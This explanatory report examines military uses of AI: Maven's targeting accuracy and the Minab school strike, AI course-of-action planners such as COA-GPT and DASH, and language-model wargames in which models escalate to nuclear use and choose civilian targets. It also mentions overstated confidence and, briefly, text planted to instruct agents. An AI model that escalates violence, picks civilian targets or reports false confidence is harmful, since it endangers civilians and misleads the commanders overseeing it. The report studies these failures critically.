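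NATO's version of the Maven Smart System reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026 and has security approval for classified networks, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. NATO's own announcement, the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, uses the narrower phrase "full technical operational capability". The software had met the alliance's requirements, but that does not show how well staffs use it. The system can run models from different companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta.

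### How accurate it is

The published accuracy figures are few and mostly old.

| Date | System and conditions | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| About December 2017 | Maven's first algorithm, on drone video from the Middle East | About 80% |
| 2021 | Experimental Air Force targeting program, in real conditions | About 25% |
| Published 2024 | Maven, overall | About 60% |
| Published 2024 | Maven, in bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% |
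| Published 2024 | Human analysts, for comparison | 84% |

The first figure is from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* and the others are from Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The figures don't show that Maven got worse between 2017 and 2024, because the tasks and conditions differed, or how it performs now. CSIS describes a dramatic improvement since the Scarlet Dragon assessment but gives no newer accuracy figure. All five figures concern object recognition, which is only one part of extraction, and none measures whether the finished assessment was right.

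A single percentage also doesn't distinguish missed objects from false alarms. A good program might find 90% of launchers and wrongly mark only 1% of other vehicles as launchers. If there are 10 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, it will find 9 of them and raise about 100 false alarms. Because launchers are so rare, only about 8% of its alerts will be right.

The Air Force program also overstated its confidence, reporting 90% when it was right about 25% of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. In odds, 90% is 9 to 1 for and 25% is 3 to 1 against, so a fusion program that used the stated confidence would overestimate the odds by a factor of 27.

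### The war in Iran and the Minab school

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces, with help from Maven, hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to CSIS, that is ten times the number possible before Maven.

Accounts of what the language models did are less consistent. *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (Washington Examiner, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Maven and Anthropic's Claude suggested hundreds of targets and supplied their locations. Military Times adds that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents.

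On that first day two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Other counts differ, and Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images, which anyone can check, show that by 2017 the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the compound, and an image from 2018 shows play markings on the ground.

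US officials have said little on the record. The Pentagon says its investigation is continuing, and the government hasn't publicly accepted responsibility. Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. His statement could be true even if people approved a wrong target from a list that software helped prepare.

Most of what is known about the inquiry comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The officials in the Los Angeles Times account said that some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes at the site. Bloomberg reported in June that one analyst had detected them as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. People involved in the inquiry said that the site was still listed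 as a Guard facility when it was entered into Maven with other possible targets, and that it became a recommended target for the first day. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, though it isn't clear why. The officials said these staff had relied too much on its AI.

According to a July CNN report, summarised in SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, the targeting databases carried warnings that some records were out of date. Senior commanders approved strikes anyway, and two of CNN's three sources said the reason was "expediency". It is unclear whether Maven showed those warnings to the staff who relied on it.

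A Palantir spokesperson said the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. Albergotti's sources blame the people who built the target lists over many years. He argues that AI might have caught the mistake by comparing old and new satellite images. People wrote the record and failed to correct it, but others may also have trusted software to make a check that it didn't make.

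United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, because US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Their finding is not a court verdict. Amnesty International also calls the strike unlawful and wants investigators to examine whether AI played a role. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. In mid-October the Pentagon's report was still unpublished, and advisers to Hegseth planned to hold it until after the November elections, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

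Readers of this coverage face the same problem as the third agent in the sawmill example. The Straits Times article also lists over-reliance on AI among the causes, but it is a Bloomberg story citing Bloomberg's own investigation. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times for its account of the analyst's note. Neither adds independent support. CNN's sources may be different people from Bloomberg's, but readers can't tell because all of them are anonymous. The New York Times and CNN both pointed to outdated data, so that claim is better supported than the one about Maven, which depends mainly on one news organisation's sources.

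### Old data, deception and possible remedies

The school was on the list because its record was out of date, and other records may be out of date too. The main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, according to The Decoder, and its automated replacement is years late. If 1% of sites changed use each year, about 68 of 1,000 sites last checked seven years ago would have a different use today. Many of these changes would be harmless, but faster planning leaves less time to find the harmful ones.

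An enemy can also create false evidence. Suppose a drone would record a launcher-like shape at the sawmill 80% of the time if a launcher were there and 20% of the time if not. If the enemy starts using wooden decoys, the 20% might rise to 60%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 4 to 1.33, and the video raises a 10% probability of a launcher to only 13%. Adding a second kind of sensor may not help, because the enemy can send false radio messages to match the decoy, and both sensors would then be picking up the same deception. An enemy can also plant text that gives an agent instructions, which is a separate danger.

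Source tracing would help most with circular reporting. Every claim would keep the identity, date and grades of the original observation through each summary, and the program would count each observation once. The filter that Xie and colleagues built for groups of agents worked on a similar principle. Secrecy makes tracing harder, since an ally may refuse to name its informant, but the ally could attach the same code number to every report based on him. Tracing wouldn't expose a decoy, because the drone's recording of it would be genuine.

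A system's confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. Developers can compare its past estimates with what happened and adjust its later estimates accordingly. This requires cases with known answers, which are scarce in war. A system calibrated in the desert may also be overconfident in a forest.

The commander should also see some disagreements directly instead of an average. The 2019 note on the Minab school in effect contradicted the official record. If the software had displayed it beside the target, someone could have asked for a new satellite image. A headquarters could also assign an agent, preferably one running on a different model, to look for evidence against each assessment.

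Palantir has since given Maven similar functions, which re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might rule it out, according to a person familiar with the work who spoke to Bloomberg. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many they had missed or how many valid targets they had wrongly flagged. More flags may not be enough if CNN is right that commanders approved strikes in February despite the warnings they already had.

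## Planning and recommending courses of action

Once the intelligence section has judged where the enemy is, the operations section works out what its own side should do. Officers learn a fixed sequence of steps for this. AI agents can draft something at every step and write a whole plan in seconds. Measuring the plan's quality is harder, and most published measurements come from the organisations that run the projects or sell the tools.

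### From a mission to a choice

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, divide planning into four steps and propose AI techniques for each. Park works at South Korea's defence ministry, and his co-authors work at a university and the country's defence research agency. Their design is a proposal, not a working system. Applied to the fuel convoy and the damaged bridge, the steps would look like this:

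| Step | What the staff does | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | Reads the higher headquarters' order and works out the purpose, tasks and limits | Extract the tasks and limits from the text |
| Development | Drafts several courses of action: repair the bridge, take the longer road, use the ford | Generate plans from the map, the enemy's positions and the list of friendly units |
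| Analysis | Plays each plan through against what the enemy will probably do | Simulate each plan and estimate its losses and chance of success |
| Comparison and choice | Scores the plans, after which the commander picks one | Rank the plans and explain the ranking |

Park and colleagues think mission analysis needs the most precision, because a mistake there carries over into every plan. Part of the work is finding tasks that the order implies but doesn't list. For example, an order to deliver fuel by morning may omit the need to guard the ford while the trucks cross.

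*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a trial of this step at the US Army's staff college. Fourteen students analysed a mission by hand in about five hours. Two other students built a set of agents on a Palantir platform and finished in two hours, including one hour setting up the agents. One agent listed tasks, limits and shortages, another analysed the enemy and the terrain, and a third merged their results into a mission statement and a timeline. A fourth made the slides without access to the original order, so it couldn't have detected anything the others had left out.

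Weist and Kepley report that the agents' briefing was rated 60% equivalent to the students' briefing, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. A score of 100% meant an exact match, so the agents couldn't score higher than the students, even though Weist and Kepley thought the agents' mission statement was clearer. The agents' briefing also lacked a risk assessment, which Weist and Kepley attributed to gaps in the instructions. The trial compared only two teams, and Weist and Kepley don't say who did the scoring. The trial suggests that agents can save a staff many hours of writing, but not that their analysis is complete.

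### Rules, optimisation and language models

Planning software is much older than language models. A rule-based planner might reject any route with a bridge that cannot carry the heaviest truck. Park and colleagues consider such rules good enough for simple jobs such as marking the area of operations on a map, but they doubt that rules can cover all the variables in a modern battle.

Numerical optimisation expresses a goal as a number and searches for the plan with the best value. Suppose 60 trucks must reach the battalion. The road takes four hours and the ford takes two, but the ford's banks will turn to mud after 20 trucks. To minimise total driving time, the program would send 20 trucks through the ford and 40 by road, for 200 truck-hours instead of the 240 needed if all went by road. It can prove that no other split is better on those figures. But it would not account for the danger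 of dividing the convoy, because the formula doesn't include it.

Reinforcement learning is a related method in which a program plays a simulated battle repeatedly and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. This can produce skilful play on one map, but the program may need more training for a new map or enemy force.

A language model can draft a plan directly from an order in ordinary English, without being retrained for each new map. However, the way it generates text doesn't guarantee that the plan stays within the bridge limit or the fuel supply. A combined system could use a language model to draft the plan, an optimiser to work out the timetable and a set of rules to check the result. Park and colleagues recommend a mixture of this kind. They also note that several countries are developing planning systems, but that secrecy makes it hard to tell how mature these are.

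### COA-GPT

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested one of the first planners built on a language model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo short extracts from military doctrine, a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of every unit. The model had to command each friendly unit either to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. An officer could then ask for changes in plain language.

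The test took place in a modified version of the strategy game *StarCraft II*. A friendly force of 16 units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The force gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for each of its own units that retreated over a bridge or was destroyed. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times.

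The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert on average and above earlier reinforcement-learning programs, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Scores rose when the researchers added two fixed pieces of advice, including one telling both aviation units to attack the enemy's aircraft. The advice came from people who knew the scenario, so the improvement depends partly on their knowledge.

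COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because it gave commands only at the start, while the expert could redirect units throughout the battle. Apart from one aviation unit on a fixed patrol, enemy units only moved to set positions and fired at whatever came into range. The test therefore shows that a language model can write a workable plan against a passive defender, but not how well the plan would work against an enemy that reacted.

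Two years later the system was still a research tool. The U.S. Army said it took the system to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, where leaders could show what they wanted by drawing on a shared map. Its announcement included no results.

### The DASH experiments

The most detailed public figures on AI planning come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each experiment, software teams have about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The tools fit into a framework that divides a battle into "actionable entities", such as an enemy tank or a friendly aircraft low on fuel, and proposes actions for each. The aim is for AI to draft plans as a staff officer would rather than issue orders as a commander, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational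 Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

At DASH 1 in April 2025, four companies and an Air Force coding team built tools to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable against each entity. American and Canadian battle managers handled one scenario without the tools, then a similar one with them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the tools cut average decision time to a seventh and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about as many errors as people made. But since the battle managers always used the tools second, some of the gain may have come from practice.

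**DASH 2** followed in the summer of 2025, with six companies and the in-house team. The task was to choose the best available weapon for a target already identified. According to Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the machines answered in under ten seconds, and two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. She describes their accuracy as equal to people's. Only 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, although a single change to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%.

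Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force was more cautious. He said that the software had produced 10 courses of action in about eight seconds while the human staff produced three in 16 minutes, but that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A reader would need to know about both the weapon and the weather to notice the error.

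The speed figures also depend on what is counted. By Claude's numbers, the machine delivered its set of plans 120 times faster than the staff delivered theirs. Breaking Defense compared the number of plans produced per unit of time and got a factor of 400. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave a factor of 16.

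DASH 3, held in September 2025, required complete courses of action. Seven teams took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the machines took less than a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people, and that 97% of the best machine's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the people's plans.

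### What 6,000 options are worth

A tool that generates 6,000 solutions to 20 problems gives the staff an average of 300 options per problem. The table shows how many of those 300 would be invalid at different validity rates. The last column shows the chance that three options picked at random are all valid.

| Valid options | Invalid among 6,000 | Invalid per problem | Three random picks all valid |
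|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,800 | 90 | 34% |
| 90% | 600 | 30 | 73% |
| 97% | 180 | 9 | 91% |

The 70% row is an illustration, since the Air Force hasn't linked that rate to either of the tools that produced 6,000 solutions. If a battle manager needed one minute to check an option, checking all 6,000 would take 100 hours, so in practice people would look only at the top of the list. The DASH 2 tools ranked their options by the situation and the commander's intent, and in most cases gave reasons, according to Collins. A good ranking would put valid options first, but a program that doesn't account for cloud when it generates options probably won't when it ranks them either, and the top three could all fail for the same reason.

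### How fair the DASH 3 comparison is

The headline result compares the best of several tools with typical people. Even if all the tools were equally good, one would score highest by luck. For example, if seven tools each produced valid plans 80% of the time and graders examined 30 plans from each, the top score would be about 90% on average. The Air Force hasn't published the scores of the other DASH 3 tools or of the best human crew.

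The human planners also worked under unusual handicaps, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately set problems beyond their normal training, kept them under time pressure and replaced the classified data they normally use with unclassified approximations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Commanders would presumably have noticed if real staffs produced invalid plans more than half the time, so the 48% probably reflects the difficulty of the test.

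Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of missile and jammer performance, and people forgot or misremembered some of the contents. The company with the winning tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand. Some of the machine's lead may have come from memory and preparation, and officers with a well-organised, searchable copy of the same documents might have narrowed that lead.

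The Air Force graded the plans itself. Henley's article doesn't define "viable and tactically valid", give the number of plans graded, or state whether the graders knew which ones came from a machine. A small sample alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If the human figure came from 25 plans, of which 12 passed, the usual margin of error would put the human rate between about 30% and 67%, still far below 97%. A grader's preference for the machine, or a definition of validity that suited software, would be harder to rule out.

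The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so staff manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output) in DASH 3. But choosing an infrared weapon on a cloudy day isn't a hallucination in the usual sense, and a test with so little weather can't show that the developers have fixed that kind of mistake.

Henley writes for the public affairs office of an Air Force wing, and most of the figures come from the officers in charge of the programme, who called them "initial results". Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the output "80% solutions" that gave her a place to start. Her description is a better guide to how a staff might use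 such tools than the contest between people and machines. It also suggests a fairer experiment, in which crews with the tools compete against equally trained crews without them and graders don't know which crews used the tools.

The Air Force continued the series in May 2026 with a follow-on experiment called MASH. Officials reported faster decisions while the analysis was still under way, according to Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*. In a later DASH, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew, and rival companies' tools ran on a government-owned orchestrator. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* explains that this arrangement makes the department less dependent on a single supplier. It would also make it easier to give every tool the same problems and publish all the scores.

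### Thunderforge and the 36% claim

DASH deals with decisions that take minutes. Thunderforge, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in March 2025, is meant for the slower planning of campaigns across a region. Scale AI leads the project, which also uses Anduril's Lattice software and Microsoft's language models. The first users are Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the Pentagon asked for tools that could summarise large amounts of information, draft operations plans and orders, and wargame courses of action automatically. Scale AI promised that its agents would work "always under human oversight". If the system does well, the Defense Innovation Unit plans to offer it to the other combatant commands.

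Press coverage in October 2026 reported that planning teams had completed mission analysis 36% faster, with output as good as or better than that of control groups. *Media Monitor* (2026), an item on the website Newsroom America, attributes the report to Breaking Defense and the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization". The item also presents a new eBook by Scale AI for senior military leaders and the staffs who support planning.

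The item doesn't name a study or give the number of teams, the task or how quality was judged. It also doesn't make clear whether the teams used Thunderforge. The figure is plausible, since it would shorten a five-hour analysis to about three hours and ten minutes, a smaller saving than in the staff college trial. But until readers know who did the "independent testing" and can examine the method, the figure is best treated as a contractor's claim.

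Scale AI's other publications differ in how much they claim. In June, Tadross and Jonker (2026) wrote in *Agentic Warfare* that AI is "unreliable without humans" and that the Pentagon must still learn where it adds value in planning. In July, *The Agentic Coalition* (2026) described agents as "already proven" in American pilot systems, but left the operational evidence to later papers. Some think-tank research also has ties to the industry. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, recommend sustained experiments with agents. The Pentagon's AI office funded their report, and Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI. These ties are a reason to want an independent test, though they don't make the recommendations wrong.

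### How a ranking can settle the choice

A commander who picks from a ranked list of plans may have little left to decide, partly because of the objective, the formula that turns each plan into a score. To see how this works with the points from the COA-GPT test, suppose two plans both get 14 units across the river.

| | Enemy units destroyed | Own units lost | Score if a loss costs 10 | Score if a loss costs 20 |
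|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 15 | 9 | 200 | 110 |
| Plan B | 8 | 3 | 190 | 160 |

Under Goecks and Waytowich's scoring formula, Plan A ranks first, although it loses three times as many units as Plan B. If the formula subtracted twice as many points for each lost unit, Plan B would win easily. The choice of weight is a judgment about how many of her own soldiers a commander will risk to destroy the enemy's. The formula also gives no points for taking the objective, which was the purpose of the mission. This hardly matters in a game, but a staff that adopted such a formula without reading it would let a programmer decide how many soldiers to risk.

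Agents may also choose the criteria for comparing courses of action. In the staff college trial, the agent that merged the other agents' work proposed these criteria. If officers accepted them and a second agent then applied them, software would have both supplied the criteria and evaluated the courses of action.

The list may also leave out the best plan. Just choosing which of the four bridges each of the 16 units should cross gives 4¹⁶ combinations, or about 4.3 billion. Park and colleagues write that current AI can generate all possible courses of action, given the right data, but no program could present that many to a commander, and most would be trivial variations. The software has to discard nearly all of them, and the rule for discarding affects the outcome as much as the ranking does. Goecks and Waytowich asked their model for plans that differed significantly from one another,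 a normal requirement in military planning. Without such a rule, a list of 300 options might contain only variations on using the bridge and omit the ford.

A third problem is that the list doesn't show the assumptions behind it. An infrared weapon may rank first on the assumption of a clear sky. Assumptions about the enemy can do more damage. In the design by Park and colleagues, the program plays each friendly plan against the enemy's most likely course of action. Suppose the enemy has a 55% chance of defending the river and a 45% chance of withdrawing to the hills. Plan C succeeds 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, while Plan D succeeds 70% and 60% of the time.

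Plan C has an 80% chance of success against the enemy's more likely action, compared with 70% for Plan D. Across both possible actions, Plan C's chance is 0.55 × 80% + 0.45 × 20%, or 53%, compared with 65.5% for Plan D. A ranking based only on the more likely action would therefore favour the worse plan, even though every figure behind it was correct. The result also depends on how realistically the simulated enemy behaves, which is a separate problem when a language model plays the enemy.

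A human staff may also favour a plan for poor reasons, such as the commander seeming to like it, but officers usually argue about such things in front of one another. Weist and Kepley acknowledge the concern that an agent's well-organised text could hide trade-offs that those arguments would reveal.

Some remedies are fairly easy to adopt. The commander can set the criteria and weights before anyone generates a plan, and the software can show how far each weight would have to change before another plan came first. Park and colleagues want the system to explain how it reached each predicted outcome and show at which phase a plan gained or lost its advantage. The software could also list the types of plan it discarded, with reasons, and test the leading plans against several enemy actions. A list of discarded plans can't include one the software never generated, so an officer could sketch her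 own course of action before opening the agent's list and, if it isn't there, ask why.

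## Wargames played by language models and the risk of escalation

A plan that beats a passive enemy may fail against one that reacts, so staffs test their plans in wargames, simulated conflicts in which players make decisions and see the consequences. Some wargames are for teaching or for exploring a new problem. An analytic wargame is more like a scientific experiment. Its designers run the game many times, changing one condition and holding the rest constant, to test a hypothesis such as whether guarding a ford makes the enemy less likely to attack it.

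In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) complain that most of the supposedly analytic wargames they have reviewed lack adequate statistics and control runs. Human players are expensive, and their backgrounds and moods affect the results. Language models appeal to game designers because they can play the same crisis hundreds of times. But in some experiments models have used nuclear weapons in most of their games, and researchers disagree about whether the models or the games are the cause.

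### What a model does in a game

In a wargame, a language model can act as a player, making decisions for a country or commander, or as an adviser, recommending moves to a human player. It can also act as an umpire, deciding what each move achieves, or as a narrator, writing the scenario and reporting events. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) describes a British study that ranked such uses by ambition. Transcribing the players' speech needs only existing technology, while umpiring is risky but could bring large benefits.

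A language model acting as umpire can escalate a wargame by misdescribing a move, because the players treat its account as fact. Suppose Blue sends fuel trucks over a bridge and the model describes an "armoured advance". Red will then respond to an attack that Blue never made. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among five ways such games can fail.

A turn from a real experiment shows how the parts fit together. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. In one game, GPT-5.2 and Gemini each faced the overthrow of their government if they lost. The last turn went as follows:

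1. **State of the world.** The program gave each model the balance of territory and forces, and a record of what the other side had recently announced and done.
2. **Private reasoning.** Each model assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it did, and forecast an all-out conventional attack.
3. **Chosen action.** Each model announced an intention and chose an action, without seeing the other's choice. GPT-5.2 chose several small nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets".
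4. **Adjudication.** The program compared the two actions, adjusted territory and forces, and drew random numbers for accidents. An accident turned GPT-5.2's strikes into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.
5. **Updated state.** The program recorded the result and ended the game. In an earlier turn, both models would have seen the attack in their next briefing, but only GPT-5.2 would have known that it was an accident.

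Payne's umpire was ordinary code with fixed rules. In several other experiments, a language model worked out or summarised the consequences of moves, so one model's wording could influence the next model's choice.

### The first experiments

Much of the later work builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, as the leaders of eight invented countries. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions remained more common than escalatory ones. Some models got into arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5,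 according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents, which is a serious weakness in a model meant to play a particular enemy.

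In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted Rivera and Mukobi's software to study targeting. Three models each played 30 games about an air war, ten in each of three regions. In every game, one model controlled all six countries for 14 turns, and each country chose three actions a turn from a menu of 30. Half the actions on the menu were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

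| Model | Games with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per game | Dual-use strikes per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The number of civilian strikes differed significantly only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and it did not vary significantly with the region of the war. To score severity, Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll based on three recent real attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average expected toll rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

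Six countries each take three actions in each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 choices per game. Random choices would hit about 42 civilian targets per game, since these make up a sixth of the options. Even LLaMA-3.1 chose fewer than four. The models therefore mostly avoided civilian targets, but not reliably enough for a planner to use them without checking their choices. Drinkall concedes that the large number of strike options may have encouraged violence, and the study had no human players for comparison.

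### What newer models did

Payne's tournament used more recent models. It consisted of 21 games and 329 turns, and each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000, with the first nuclear strike at 450, but showed the models only the descriptions of the actions.

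| Model | Reached 450 or more | Reached 850 or more (threat to destroy cities) | Reached 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 95% of the games, and many news reports gave this as the rate of nuclear use. The true rate may be lower, because two of the actions above 450, at 850 and 950, are threats, and the 95% could include games in which a player made such a threat but no one fired a nuclear weapon. GPT-5.2's 14% represents two games, and in both an accident raised a less extreme choice to 1,000. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

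Payne also reports accidents in 86% of games. The program generated these at random, with a probability of 5% to 15% for each nuclear-level action. At 10%, a game with 15 such actions has a 79% chance of at least one accident. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrongly presents the accidents as cases in which the models went further than their own reasoning supported.

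Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had less alarming results. It used single questions instead of a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about how far a state should escalate in a crisis. The researchers varied the state and the framing to produce 9,514 prompts and gave each one to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

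Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, threats and use ranged from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so the developers' nationality doesn't explain the difference.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, which makes their results easier to compare. The results differ partly because one study counts games and the other counts answers. A player with an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon at each decision would use one in about 20% of games lasting 11 turns. But GPT-5.2 reached 450 in all eight of its games with a deadline, and those games lasted about 11 turns on average. The difference in counting therefore can't explain the whole gap, and the design of Payne's game may explain some of the rest.

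### Why the models escalate

Payne's rules give territory to whichever side chooses the more forceful action, in proportion to how much more forceful it is. A side that makes a concession loses ground unless its opponent concedes more. The models didn't know the hidden values, but they saw the balance of territory change every turn and could learn from it. Another rule gives a threat against cities its full value only after one side has used a nuclear weapon. These rules often made it a good strategy to avoid concessions and cross the nuclear threshold, whatever a model's general attitude to war.

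The rules can't be the only cause, because models behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and never went beyond hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities within 16 turns.

The most direct evidence for the importance of goals comes from League and Dawson. They had models play two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, and let them set their own aims and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The crisis ended without war, and did so again when League and Dawson gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. But when they instead told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Each version had only a few runs, and League and Dawson say they can't tell whether the goals, the lack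 of a menu or something else explains the difference from Payne's results.

A fixed menu can also leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "None of the above" added as an option. The models chose it in 19% of answers to crisis questions and 39% of answers to other questions. They could then propose an alternative. Experts matched 28 of the 40 alternatives to the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. In this test, the menu made the models look somewhat more aggressive than they were, but it usually didn't change their basic choice.

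**Deadlines** may also make models escalate further. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline, and the median of its highest action per game rose from 175 to 900. Payne concludes that time pressure overcame its restraint. But the games with deadlines also had different stories. One briefing warned of an imminent nuclear attack and stated that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. A cleaner test would use the same briefing with and without a time limit.

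Role instructions visibly influenced the models' reasoning. Payne describes Gemini as a "madman" because it treated unpredictability as a strategy. However, one of the game's two leaders was described in his profile as unpredictable, with a style that was "intuitive with bravado". Gemini repeated that phrase when explaining its own behaviour, so it was partly playing the character in its instructions. Payne replies that all three models played both leaders and kept their distinctive habits in either role.

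Another explanation is the text that models learn from. League and Dawson cite an argument by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie that this text contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about how crises calm down. Later training may make models more cautious. Developers reward models for answers that human raters prefer, and Payne suspects that this made GPT-5.2 cautious until it faced certain defeat. Outsiders can't test either idea properly, because the companies don't disclose their training data and methods.

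The players also have nothing to lose. Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University as saying that AI models may not understand "stakes" as people do. Human players aren't in danger either, and League and Dawson note that games make people more inclined to act than they would be in reality. It is therefore fairer to compare models with people playing the same game, as Lamparth and colleagues did, than with leaders in a real crisis.

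### How easily the results change

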